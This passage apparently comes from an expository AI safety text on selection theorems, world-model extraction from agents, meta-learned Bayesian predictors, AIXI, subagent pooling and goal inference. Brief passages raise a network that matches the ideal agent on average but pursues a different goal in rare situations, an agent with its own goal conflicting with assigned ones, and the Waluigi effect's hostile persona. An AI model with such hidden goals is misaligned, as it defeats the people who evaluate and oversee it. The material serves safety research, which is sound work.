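All the measures so far describe how a system behaves, but some researchers hope to prove that only systems with a certain internal structure can achieve certain kinds of success. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, calls such results selection theorems, because training and evolution both select systems that perform well. With a strong enough selection theorem, an engineer could infer from a network's test results that it contained a planner, without finding the planner among its weights.

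### The agent structure problem

Alex Altair, who also works on AI safety, poses the most ambitious version of this question as the agent structure problem, which is to find the conditions under which agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. He calls behaviour agent-like if it steers the world towards particular outcomes in a wide range of environments. He calls a structure agent-like if it has roughly three parts: a world model that learns from observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that selects among the predicted outcomes.

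Suppose we run every policy in some large class in many different environments for $t$ steps, and discard those whose performance falls more than $\delta$ short of the ideal. The remaining policies need not have the three parts. The standard counterexample is a lookup table, which lists every possible sequence of observations with the action to take after it, and contains no model, plans or values. For any policy that performs well, there is a table that behaves identically, so no test of performance can eliminate every table.

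Tables are enormous, though. One that covers up to ten cold-or-warm readings has 2,046 rows, and one that covers up to 100 has about $2.5\times10^{30}$. Altair therefore suggests also discarding every policy whose description is longer than some limit $n$. He would like to prove that every remaining policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\text{struct}(\pi)\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon(t,\delta,n),$$

where "struct" measures agent-like structure from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent, and $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero as the test gets longer and the shortfall gets smaller. He says that this is not even a conjecture yet, because "struct" and several of the other terms have no definition. Limiting the length may not be enough either. A program that always keeps to the left-hand wall gets out of every maze without loops, and it is very short. The environments have to be varied enough that no such trick works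 in all of them.

Most of the theorems proved so far are about the world model. An early one, the good regulator theorem of 1970, shows only that some optimal controller chooses its actions deterministically from the state of the system, as Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. A controller that always does the same thing meets this description, so the theorem does not show what it is famous for, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt offer a stronger theorem in its place.

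### A choice between two treatments

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision after observing some of its surroundings. Its utility $U$ depends on the decision and on other variables, some of which it may not see, and a causal model describes how these variables affect one another. An experimenter then changes the surroundings, by fixing a variable, shifting it or flipping it, or by choosing at random among several such changes. The agent learns which change $\sigma$ the experimenter made, but gets no practice under the new conditions. Its policy $\pi_\sigma$ must still have low regret:

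$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\delta \quad\text{for every change } \sigma,$$

where $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best policy after the change. They compare this to a doctor who moves to a new ward, where the patients have all had some treatment with known effects, and who has to make good decisions from the first day.

The proof works by finding the changes at which the agent's decision switches and calculating the causal model from them. The following example reconstructs that method in its simplest form, with invented numbers.

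A doctor has to choose between an antibiotic and an antiviral drug without knowing whether a patient's infection is bacterial or viral. The right drug is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Every patient on the ward takes an immunosuppressant, and a proportion $\theta$ of them have bacterial infections. We want to find out $\theta$ just by watching what the doctor prescribes. Imagine that an experimenter makes the infection viral in a fraction $\lambda$ of patients, chosen at random, and tells the doctor the fraction but not who they are. The expected advantage of the antibiotic is then

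$$(1-\lambda)(2\theta-1)-\lambda.$$

As the experimenter raises $\lambda$ from zero, an optimal doctor keeps prescribing the antibiotic until this expression reaches zero, and then switches. If she switches at $\lambda=0.375$, then $2\theta-1=0.375/0.625=0.6$, so the experimenter can infer from her prescriptions that the probability $\theta$ is $0.8$, even though she never stated it.

The experimenter now takes every patient off the immunosuppressant and repeats the test. If the doctor switches at $\lambda=1/6$, her prescriptions fit a $\theta$ of 0.6, so she has learned that the immunosuppressant affects which kind of infection people get. She could not have learned this from hospital records alone, because they would look the same if doctors had simply given the immunosuppressant more often to patients who already had bacterial infections.

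Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all decision problems of this kind, the optimal policies under all such changes determine the whole causal model of the variables that affect the utility, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions are finely tuned. For instance, a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average never affects the best decision, so it can't be inferred from the agent's decisions.

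A second theorem covers imperfect agents. If the doctor's regret is at most 0.08, she may switch anywhere between $\lambda=0.325$ and $\lambda=0.425$, which puts $\theta$ between 0.74 and 0.87. Halving that limit narrows the range for $\theta$ to between 0.77 and 0.83. In general, when the regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it, and weak causal links may go undetected. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can work out a low-regret policy for every change.

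The theorem builds on the definition of agents in *Discovering Agents*, but it applies only to agents that are far more adaptable than the mouse on ice. They must adapt immediately and almost perfectly to changes in every relevant variable, which few doctors could do. Richens and Everitt expect, but don't prove, that an agent that adapts to fewer changes has learned less of the causal model. They also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the utility, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that decides whether to switch on a heater when the utility depends on the temperature.

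### Agents that accept any goal

A later theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does cover heater switches. It keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. These transition probabilities are the world model that the theorem recovers.

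A goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a\mid h,\psi)$ takes the history $h$ and a goal $\psi$ as inputs. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals are sequences of simple goals, or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. For example, "clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger" has a depth of three. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to some depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. With $\delta=0.1$, it must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves 80% of the time.

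Suppose the temperature network accepts goals like these, and an observer wants to know how likely a cold room is to be warm at the next reading if the heater is on. The observer gives the network a goal with two alternatives:

- press a blue button, then switch the heater on in a cold room ten times, with the room warm at the next reading at most $k$ times
- press a red button, then do the same, with the room warm at the next reading more than $k$ times

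The network has no control over how often the heater works, so only its choice of button matters. If the heater warms the room 70% of the time, the chances are as follows:

| $k$ | Warm at most $k$ times | Warm more than $k$ times | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Blue |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Blue |

The observer raises $k$ from zero until the network first presses blue. This happens at $k = 7$, and dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives the correct probability of 0.7. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the complete world model.

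A less competent network might switch a little early or late. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat P$ nevertheless satisfies

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each attempt takes up two steps of the goal and the button takes up one, so a depth of 101 allows 50 attempts. For a transition probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is

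$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.5\times0.5}{100\times0.9}}\approx0.075.$$

The estimate therefore lies between about 0.425 and 0.575. This bound is conservative because it uses an inequality that holds for any distribution with the same mean and variance. One can also calculate the estimate directly. Pressing blue at $k=24$ would succeed only 80% as often as pressing red, and pressing red at $k=25$ would succeed only 80% as often as pressing blue. A network with a failure rate of 0.1 can do neither, so it must switch at exactly 25, which gives an estimate of 0.5.

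Long goals can make up for a high failure rate. At a depth of 1,001, the bound is 0.071 even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy. Rare events are harder to recover. If the heater starts a fire once in every 100 uses, the most likely number of fires in 50 uses is zero. A perfect agent therefore presses blue at $k=0$, and the algorithm estimates the probability of a fire as zero. Anyone using the extracted model to check an AI system's plans for safety would need much deeper goals to find such risks.

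Agents that look only one step ahead need no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for every goal that must be achieved immediately after the first action, it gives no information about the size of any transition probability. Such an agent only has to pick the action that makes the desired state most likely. A thermostat can do its job perfectly without a model of the room, because switching the heater on may be the best way to warm the room whether it works 60% or 99% of the time.

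### Testing the extraction algorithm

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the algorithm in randomly generated environments with 20 states, five actions and 2,000 transition probabilities. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them, but the algorithm still worked. With goals of depth 50, its average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

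It is encouraging that the method tolerates such failures, but every one of these agents had learned an explicit model of its environment and planned with it. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover such a model using only the agent's choices. It does not test the more interesting question of whether a network trained without an explicit model ends up with one.

### Randomness and hidden states

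The theorem assumes an agent that never acts at random, sees everything and is competent at every goal up to a given depth. Real networks meet none of these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that picked its button by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. The bound is also weaker, rising from 0.075 to about 0.12 in the example with 50 attempts.

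Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. A goal about 50 attempts, written out in full, lists every possible order of successes and failures, which makes over a quadrillion alternatives. Cifuentes uses goals with only two alternatives, such as "the heater works once" or "the heater fails seven times in a row". If the heater works 20% of the time, the chances of these are 0.20 and 0.21, so an optimal agent chooses the seven failures. If the second alternative is eight failures instead, the agent chooses the single success, because the chance of eight failures is only 0.17. We can infer from these two choices that the probability is between 0.188 and 0.204.

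The same paper extends the theorem to environments that the agent sees only partly. Oddly, the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as often as the goal requires, without knowing when it has done so. It needs to know the transition probability only to choose its first action. Cifuentes notes that the result depends on stating goals in terms of the hidden states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an agent in a completely uninformative environment can be optimal while knowing nothing.

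*Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) shows that any agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts what it will observe. The result assumes that an observer can restart the environment and recreate an earlier history, and so question the agent repeatedly in the same situation. Recreating the situation only approximately adds a small error but requires exponentially fewer samples. The assumption would be hard to meet with a robot, but it suits a language model, because anyone can start a new conversation with the same text.

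### Average performance and memory

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, drops the requirement that an agent be competent at every goal. It only has to do well on average over the goals the observer uses. This is much closer to how people evaluate networks, but it also changes what one can conclude. If $\bar\delta$ is the average regret and $m$ the number of attempts in each goal, the average error in the estimated transition probabilities is at most about

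$$\frac{t_\gamma}{\sqrt m}+\frac{\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)},\qquad t_\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}},\quad c(\gamma)=\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma},$$

for any $\gamma$ between 0 and ½, with a further term that shrinks as $1/m$. The part that depends on $m$ disappears as the goals get longer, but the part that depends on regret does not. Since $c(\gamma)$ is less than 1, an average regret of 0.1 never guarantees an average error below 0.1. Under the earlier theorem, any failure rate below 100% was low enough if the goals were sufficiently deep. An agent that only does well on average can make serious mistakes on a few goals, and deeper goals don't remove them.

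Nayebi also proves that competent agents need memory. Suppose the temperature network has two histories that both end with a reading of 18 degrees. In the first, the room has warmed up whenever the switch was on. In the second, someone has connected a cooler, and the room has got colder. The network must bet on whether the room will be warmer after ten minutes with the switch on. The probability that it will be is 0.9 after the first history and 0.1 after the second. If the network's memory is the same after both, it must bet on "warmer" with the same probability $q$. Its chance of winning falls short of the best possible by a fraction $\tfrac89(1-q)$ after the first history and $\tfrac89 q$ after the second. The average is $\tfrac49$, whatever the value of $q$.

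A network with a lower average regret on this pair of histories must therefore be in a different internal state after each of them. Unlike the extraction theorems, this shows something about the inside of the network, which is that part of it must record how the switch has behaved. The argument also gives a minimum size for a machine with a limited number of memory states. If every pair among eight histories calls for opposite bets on some question, a machine that always bets correctly needs at least eight states.

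Bets of this kind don't reveal exact probabilities, since events with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 call for the same bet. Nayebi instead offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. As in the example of the two treatments, the point at which the agent switches reveals the probability. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.15.

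Some of the paper's other conclusions go further than its proofs. Nayebi argues that tasks in separate groups force an agent to develop "informational modularity", and that changing conditions force it to develop internal variables that resemble basic functions of emotion. The proofs show only that the agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that each group of tasks or set of conditions requires. A single memory that stores them all mixed together could do this, and nothing in the proofs requires separate modules or anything like a mood. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

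### Information, planning and goals

A lookup table could meet the conditions of every theorem in this section. The extraction algorithm uses only the policy's choice of actions, so it returns the same world model from a table as from a planner that makes the same choices. When Richens and colleagues write that agents "contain" world models, they mean that one can calculate the transition probabilities from the policy. The agent itself may not use those probabilities to choose its actions.

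Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model for planning, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. A conference summary of the work, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues), is less careful and includes the slogan "Agents = World models". The paper also presents the theorem as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour does not require explicit representations because the world is its own best model. The theorem shows that a general agent must learn how its environment works. It doesn't answer Brooks's claim about explicit representations, because a policy can carry all the information in a world model without representing it explicitly.

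The proofs also depend heavily on which goals the agent is given. Choosing between "the heater works at most 25 times out of 50" and "the heater works more than 25 times" is almost the same as answering a question about the heater's reliability, so it isn't very surprising that an agent that always chooses well knows the answer. The theorem is most informative if ordinary tasks, such as repairing a machine or running an office, contain enough choices of this kind. This seems plausible for long tasks with many uncertain steps, but nobody has proved it.

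Finding out whether a network represents and uses a model requires examining its internal activity. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's activations, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is good evidence that the network used the representation. In the maze study, by contrast, altering a single layer had no effect on a language model's choices. A representation of the current board is still only part of a world model. Planning also requires predicting what each move would lead to and comparing those predictions.

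The theorems also don't show whether a system has a goal of its own. In the 2025 theorem, the agent pursues whichever goal it is given. A navigation program can likewise find a good route to any address without having a destination of its own. If a network did have its own goal, and that goal conflicted with some of the goals people gave it, it would presumably fail at those, and the theorem would no longer guarantee an accurate model. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that might help, which requires only that the agent be competent by the standards of its own beliefs, even if these are false. The algorithm then recovers those beliefs. But the observer still has to know which goal the agent is pursuing, and inferring an unknown goal is a separate problem.

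### When does a network become an agent?

None of these theorems identifies a point in training at which a network becomes an agent, and no other published theorem seems to either. They describe a policy at one moment, regardless of how it came about. An engineer could apply them at every stage of training, but the bounds on the world model change smoothly as the network improves. The experiment with 20 states shows the same gradual change. The figures below are average errors with goals of depth 50, and each row describes a separate group of ten agents.

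| Steps of training data | Average error of the extracted model |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.157 |
| 1,000 | 0.108 |
| 2,000 | 0.077 |
| 5,000 | 0.048 |
| 8,000 | 0.039 |
| 10,000 | 0.034 |

Agents in this environment would count as having a world model after about 5,000 steps if the limit on average error were 0.05, and after about 8,000 if it were 0.04. The data give no reason to choose one limit over the other.

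The result on short-sighted agents draws a sharp boundary between goals one step ahead, which require no world model, and sufficiently deep goals, which do. A network in training may cross this boundary in some situations before others. For example, it might carry out long sequences of actions in familiar rooms while it can still only react in unfamiliar ones.

Proving Altair's inequality would bring an answer closer, because an engineer could then calculate the minimum amount of agent-like structure a network must have from its size, how long it had run and how far it fell short of the ideal. If that minimum rose gradually during training, someone would still have to decide how much structure makes an agent. A natural threshold would exist only if policies that were part planner and part lookup table were impossible or always performed badly. Nobody has shown this, and the left-hand rule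 for mazes suggests that simple tricks can perform well in suitable environments.

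## How closely trained networks approximate ideal agents

Researchers can also study trained networks by measuring how closely training makes them approximate an ideal agent. A network could behave almost optimally on the kinds of task it was trained on, stay almost optimal on new tasks, or use the same internal computation as the ideal agent. People often conflate these claims, but there is good evidence only for the first, and so far only for simple tasks.

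### Learning to predict a coin

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains how training can produce a Bayesian predictor without anyone programming Bayes's rule into it. The paper considers a form of meta-learning in which a network with memory trains on many tasks and learns to adapt to each one. Each round, the computer picks a task at random, clears the network's memory and has it predict a sequence one step at a time, without revealing the task. The loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to what came next. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network adapts only through its memory.

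Suppose each task is a coin with its own probability $\theta$ of heads, and all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The network has seen $h$ heads in $n$ tosses and now gives heads a probability $p$. Many coins in the training data produce the same record, and some fraction $q$ of them come up heads next. The network's average loss after this record is

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. Training therefore pushes the network's prediction towards $q$.

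We can work out $q$ exactly. A coin with bias $\theta$ produces a particular sequence of $h$ heads and $n-h$ tails with probability $\theta^h(1-\theta)^{n-h}$. The average over all coins is

$$\int_0^1\theta^h(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\theta=\frac{h!\,(n-h)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

For the same sequence followed by one more head, the average is $(h+1)!\,(n-h)!/(n+2)!$. Dividing the second average by the first gives

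$$q=\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

If a coin's probability of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then after two heads in two tosses, the best estimate of the chance of a third head is 3/4. Out of 1,200 such coins, about 400 start with two heads, and about 300 of those land heads again on the third toss. To predict this well, the network only has to match these frequencies.

The same argument works for any mix of tasks. The best predictor averages the predictions for all the tasks, weighting each task by its probability given the observations so far, with the training mix as the prior. If the network is trained on rewards instead, the policy with the highest average reward over the mix is, by definition, the ideal agent's policy for that prior. For example, engineers might train the temperature network in many rooms, where the switch runs a heater in 90% of them and an air conditioner in the other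 10%. The best possible network would then respond to an unexpected drop in temperature as the ideal agent did earlier, by reversing how it uses the switch.

All this assumes that the network can represent the best policy and that training finds it, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. They also argue that meta-learning can happen without anyone planning it. If a network has limited memory and trains on one very long stream of data, some memory state must keep recurring, and the stretches of data between recurrences act like separate tasks. Engineers then have little control over what the network learns to adapt to.

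### Tests against the exact optimum

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the optimum. In ten tasks, a network predicted the next item in a sequence, such as coin tosses, rolls of a three-sided die or noisy measurements. In the other four, it repeatedly chose between two levers with unknown payouts, and had to balance trying both against using the one that seemed better. Each episode lasted 20 steps. For each task, they trained ten LSTMs, which are networks that update a memory at every step.

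They then compared the networks with the ideal agents over 500 episodes. For predictions, they measured the relative entropy between the network's probabilities and the ideal ones. For the levers, they compared total rewards, because several policies can be equally good. They found the trained networks "virtually indistinguishable" from the ideal agents, and training runs that had differed early on converged to the same behaviour. Networks that saw only the last few observations did much worse.

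More recent tests use transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) tests small transformers on tasks with a known exact answer and far too many possible hypotheses to memorise. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) summarises the results. In one task, with up to 3.6 million hypotheses, the networks' uncertainty differed from the ideal by less than 0.1 bits on average, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In another, the relative entropy between the networks' answers and the exact ones was below 0.05 bits, and the networks also did well on sequences longer than those in training.

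These results are strong evidence of near-optimal behaviour on training tasks. But we can't run the same test on a language model's ordinary training text, because nobody knows what the ideal prediction would be.

### Whether the computation is also the same

An ideal coin predictor only needs to store how many heads and tails have come up, not their order. After ten tosses there are 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible numbers of heads, so 11 memory states are enough. Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells to predict coin tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. They formed a grid that closely resembled the ideal predictor's grid of counts.

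Mikulik and colleagues made this comparison more precise with the idea of simulation from computer science. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if every state of $N$ can be translated into a state of $M$ so that the two machines always move to matching states and give the same outputs. If each machine simulates the other, they perform the same computation. The researchers trained small networks to find approximate translations in both directions.

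The ideal agents simulated the trained networks very well, but simulation in the other direction was not always accurate. Mikulik and colleagues think this is probably because the networks stored more information than they needed. For example, a network may be in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, while the ideal agent is in the same state after both, so that one ideal state would have to be translated into two network states.

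Only the less successful direction can distinguish the ideal agent from a lookup table. A table with a separate state for every possible history can be translated perfectly into counts of heads and tails, so the ideal agent would simulate it too. The networks in the prediction tasks are much too small to store such a table, but they could still keep most of the history in memory and calculate each answer from it.

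Some of the other figures are also less informative than they look. Mikulik and colleagues compressed each network's memory to the number of dimensions the ideal agent needs, which was between two and four. These dimensions captured 88 to 97% of the variation in memory after training, but 93 to 98% before it, and the share fell during training in ten of the 14 tasks. Untrained networks also often matched the ideal agent's states about as closely as trained ones did, probably because a large random network tends to map each history to a different state, which preserves the information in the history.

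Even an exact match would not show that a network plans, because an ideal policy can be a simple rule once a person or a training process has done the hard computation. The ideal coin predictor only counts and divides. In the lever tasks, the ideal agent that Mikulik and colleagues used for comparison chose levers using scores calculated in advance, called Gittins indices, instead of looking ahead at every step.

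The transformer tests also found internal patterns that fit Bayes's rule. Attention weights, which control how much each part of the input contributes, closely followed the exact posterior probabilities, and activity in the last layer varied mainly along one direction that tracked uncertainty. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* looks for the same patterns in production language models and examines whether the models use them. Checking for use is essential because, in the maze study, a probe could read a map from a layer even though altering that layer changed nothing. So far, the evidence supports a partial resemblance between the computations of trained networks and those of ideal agents, and only in small networks.

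### AIXI and random programs

Since the training mix acts as a prior, a broader mix should bring a network closer to a more general ideal agent. The limit of this process is AIXI, the ideal agent with the Solomonoff prior. At each step $t$, it considers every sequence of actions $a$ and responses $e$ up to a final step $m$, and takes the action

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_t+\dots+r_m)\,\xi(e_t\dots e_m\mid\text{history},a_t\dots a_m).$$

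Each response includes a reward $r$, and $\xi$ is the average prediction of all computable environments, weighted by that prior. With two actions, two responses and 20 steps left, there are about a trillion possible futures. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI earns the highest expected reward on average over these environments, but not in every one. A variant called Self-AIXI replaces the exhaustive search with predictions of its own actions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) reports that Self-AIXI reaches the same value as AIXI under suitable assumptions, though it still relies on a universal Bayesian model.

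AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction. If a program of $K$ bits generates a sequence, the total expected squared error of Solomonoff induction's predictions is at most $K\ln2$, even if the sequence never ends. For a 100-bit program, this bound is about 69.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to train networks to approximate this ideal. They generated random programs in a simple language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs, which were at most 256 symbols long. They prove that training on such data leads to Solomonoff induction in the limit where the restrictions on the programs disappear, if the network has enough capacity and training finds the best solution. They call these two assumptions about the network and its training unrealistic.

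The clearest result came from a simpler kind of data, in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. The exact optimum is known for this data, and the largest transformer matched it. But when the sequences were 1,024 symbols long instead of 256, the transformers failed and LSTMs did best. The transformers in the 2025 tests handled longer sequences, so success beyond the training length seems to depend on the task and the details of the network.

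Nobody can calculate the ideal predictor's loss on the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on it. Every network's loss was below this limit, but the researchers acknowledge that the limit is loose, so this result does not show how close the networks came to the ideal. The transformers also improved slightly on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, without training on them. This is some evidence of transfer, but the researchers say they cannot guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

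*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports a 2018 finding by Sterkenburg that no computable approximation of Solomonoff induction can have any of its optimality properties, which is a theoretical reason to doubt that any network could have them. The experiments tested only prediction, so they don't show whether a network can learn to choose actions as AIXI does.

### Rare and unfamiliar tasks

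A network that is almost optimal on average can still be very bad at a particular task. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) bounds its extra prediction error relative to the ideal predictor. Let $\eta$ be the number of bits by which the network's average loss over a whole sequence exceeds the ideal predictor's, and let $w$ be the task's share of the training mix. Averaged over the mix, the extra error is at most of order $\eta$. On the single task it can be of order $\eta/w$, and Li and Teng prove that no better guarantee is possible in general.

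The proof uses sequences with a rare beginning. Suppose one training sequence in a million has a certain beginning. A network could guess at random for the next 10,000 symbols after it, and its average loss would rise by at most $10{,}000/1{,}000{,}000=0.01$ bits per sequence, which an engineer who looked only at the average loss would hardly notice.

Rewards allow the same kind of failure. If the reward for each episode is between 0 and 1, a policy can do anything in a situation that comes up once in a million episodes and lower its average reward by at most 0.000001. The temperature network could be that close to the ideal agent's average and still have an entirely different goal in that situation.

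Li and Teng also consider a change in the mix of tasks after training. If no task becomes more than $C$ times as common as before, the total error is at most of order $\log C+C\eta$. With $\eta=0.01$, the second term is only about 1 if some tasks become 100 times as common, but about 10,000 if they become a million times as common. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a simplified transformer, whose guaranteed closeness to the Bayesian answer weakens in proportion to how far the inputs have shifted. If a task was absent from the training mix, $w$ is zero and Li and Teng's bound gives no guarantee. Networks often generalise well to new tasks, but meta-learning theory does not explain why they should be optimal on them.

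### A network as a group of agents

The work so far compares a whole network with one ideal agent. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025; International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) instead treats a network as a group of agents. Each agent is a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, such as the possible next words. Its utility for an outcome $o$ is $\ln P_i(o)$, so it prefers outcomes to which it assigns higher probability. Lee, Kondor and Ngo chose this utility because language models are trained to maximise the log probability of text.

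The agents combine by logarithmic pooling:

$$P(o)=\frac1Z\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i},$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ sum to one and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is equivalent to taking a weighted sum of the agents' utilities and turning it back into a distribution. An agent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution $P$ than under its own.

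With only two outcomes, two agents with different beliefs can never both benefit. Suppose one gives "on" a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.9. The pool lies somewhere in between, so the second agent gets less of what it favours. With three or more outcomes, everyone can benefit. In an invented example, two agents both favour 20 degrees but differ about the alternatives:

| | 18 degrees | 20 degrees | 22 degrees |
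|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Second agent | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Simple average | 0.105 | 0.79 | 0.105 |

Each agent's expected utility rises from −0.554 on its own to −0.528 in the logarithmic pool, but falls to −0.839 under the simple average. Lee and colleagues prove that a weighted average of the distributions can never make some agents better off without making others worse off. Even with logarithmic pooling, some groups are incompatible whatever their weights, and an agent can benefit from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses.

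"Benefit" may not be the right word. Each agent in the example would most prefer that the temperature always be 20 degrees, because that outcome has the highest log probability. It would therefore prefer a constant 20 degrees to its own distribution, which is supposed to represent its goal. The pool helps both agents only because it concentrates probability on 20 degrees, the temperature they both favour most.

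The theory also doesn't determine which agents a network contains. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability splits into any number of different subagents. This resembles the old problem that every policy maximises some utility function. Requiring every subagent to benefit rules out some splits but doesn't identify one as real. Any system with a probability for each output also counts as an agent, including a thermostat that occasionally misfires.

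Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after a villainous counterpart of the video game character Luigi. Users have reported that a language model can become easier to prompt into hostility after developers train it to be helpful. The theorem concerns a network in which a benevolent component gains weight while overall behaviour changes by no more than a set amount. If the added weight alone would exceed that limit, some other change in the network must partly offset its effect.

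Suppose a network consists of a benevolent component, its exact opposite and a neutral one. The benevolent component's weight rises by 0.10, but behaviour may change only as much as it would with a rise of 0.04. The opposite component must then gain at least 0.06, and the neutral one must lose at least 0.16. If behaviour is free to change by the full 0.10, the opposite component need not gain anything. The theorem therefore applies only when something, such as a penalty for departing from the original model, limits how much behaviour can change. It does not show that training a model to be benevolent generally strengthens a hostile persona.

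The paper also states a simpler version, in which there is one antagonistic component and no other component loses weight. This version cannot occur, because the weights must still sum to one. The antagonist would therefore have to lose weight, which would change behaviour by more than the theorem permits. The general inequality still holds, because the extra weight can come from components that are neutral or only weakly aligned with the benevolent one.

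Lee and colleagues also prove that when behaviour may change only slightly, to a first approximation, bringing out the antagonist and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than reinforcing the benevolent component alone. To use this result, developers would need to know which component was the antagonist. The theory does not identify it, and Lee and colleagues say that the components need not correspond to any recognisable persona or circuit in a trained model.

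## Whether goals can be recovered without knowing the planning algorithm

An engineer who suspects that a network has acquired a goal will want to know which one. Research on inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from behaviour, while *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives a score for how far a system can be seen as pursuing a goal at all.

Most research on inferring goals from behaviour concerns people. A robot that copies everything a driver does can't become a better driver than she is, and it has nothing to copy in a situation she never met. If it knew what she was trying to achieve, it could work out what to do for itself. But her behaviour depends on both her goals and how she turns them into actions. If she always brakes late, she may enjoy speed, or she may misjudge distances. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences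 of irrational agents*, show that an observer who assumes nothing about how a person plans can't rule out any goal.

### Every goal fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner as a function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $p(R)$. The planner includes all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair $(p,R)$ is a possible explanation of a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. They make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that she knows the environment and the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up.

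The temperature network's policy has two actions, switching the heater on when the reading is cold and off when it is warm. The comfort reward function $R$ gives 1 for heating a cold room or leaving a warm one unheated, and 0 otherwise. Its negation, $-R$, gives −1 and 0 in the same cases, so its value is higher for the actions that cause discomfort. A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and an anti-greedy planner takes the one with the lowest. A fixed planner returns the temperature network's policy whatever the reward function is.

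| Planner | Goal is comfort | Goal is discomfort | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Thermostat | Reverse | Any policy |
| Anti-greedy | Reverse | Thermostat | Any policy |
| Fixed | Thermostat | Thermostat | Thermostat |

Five of the nine combinations of goal and planning algorithm always produce the thermostat's policy. The network may have comfort as its goal and choose the best actions for achieving it, or have discomfort as its goal and choose the worst.

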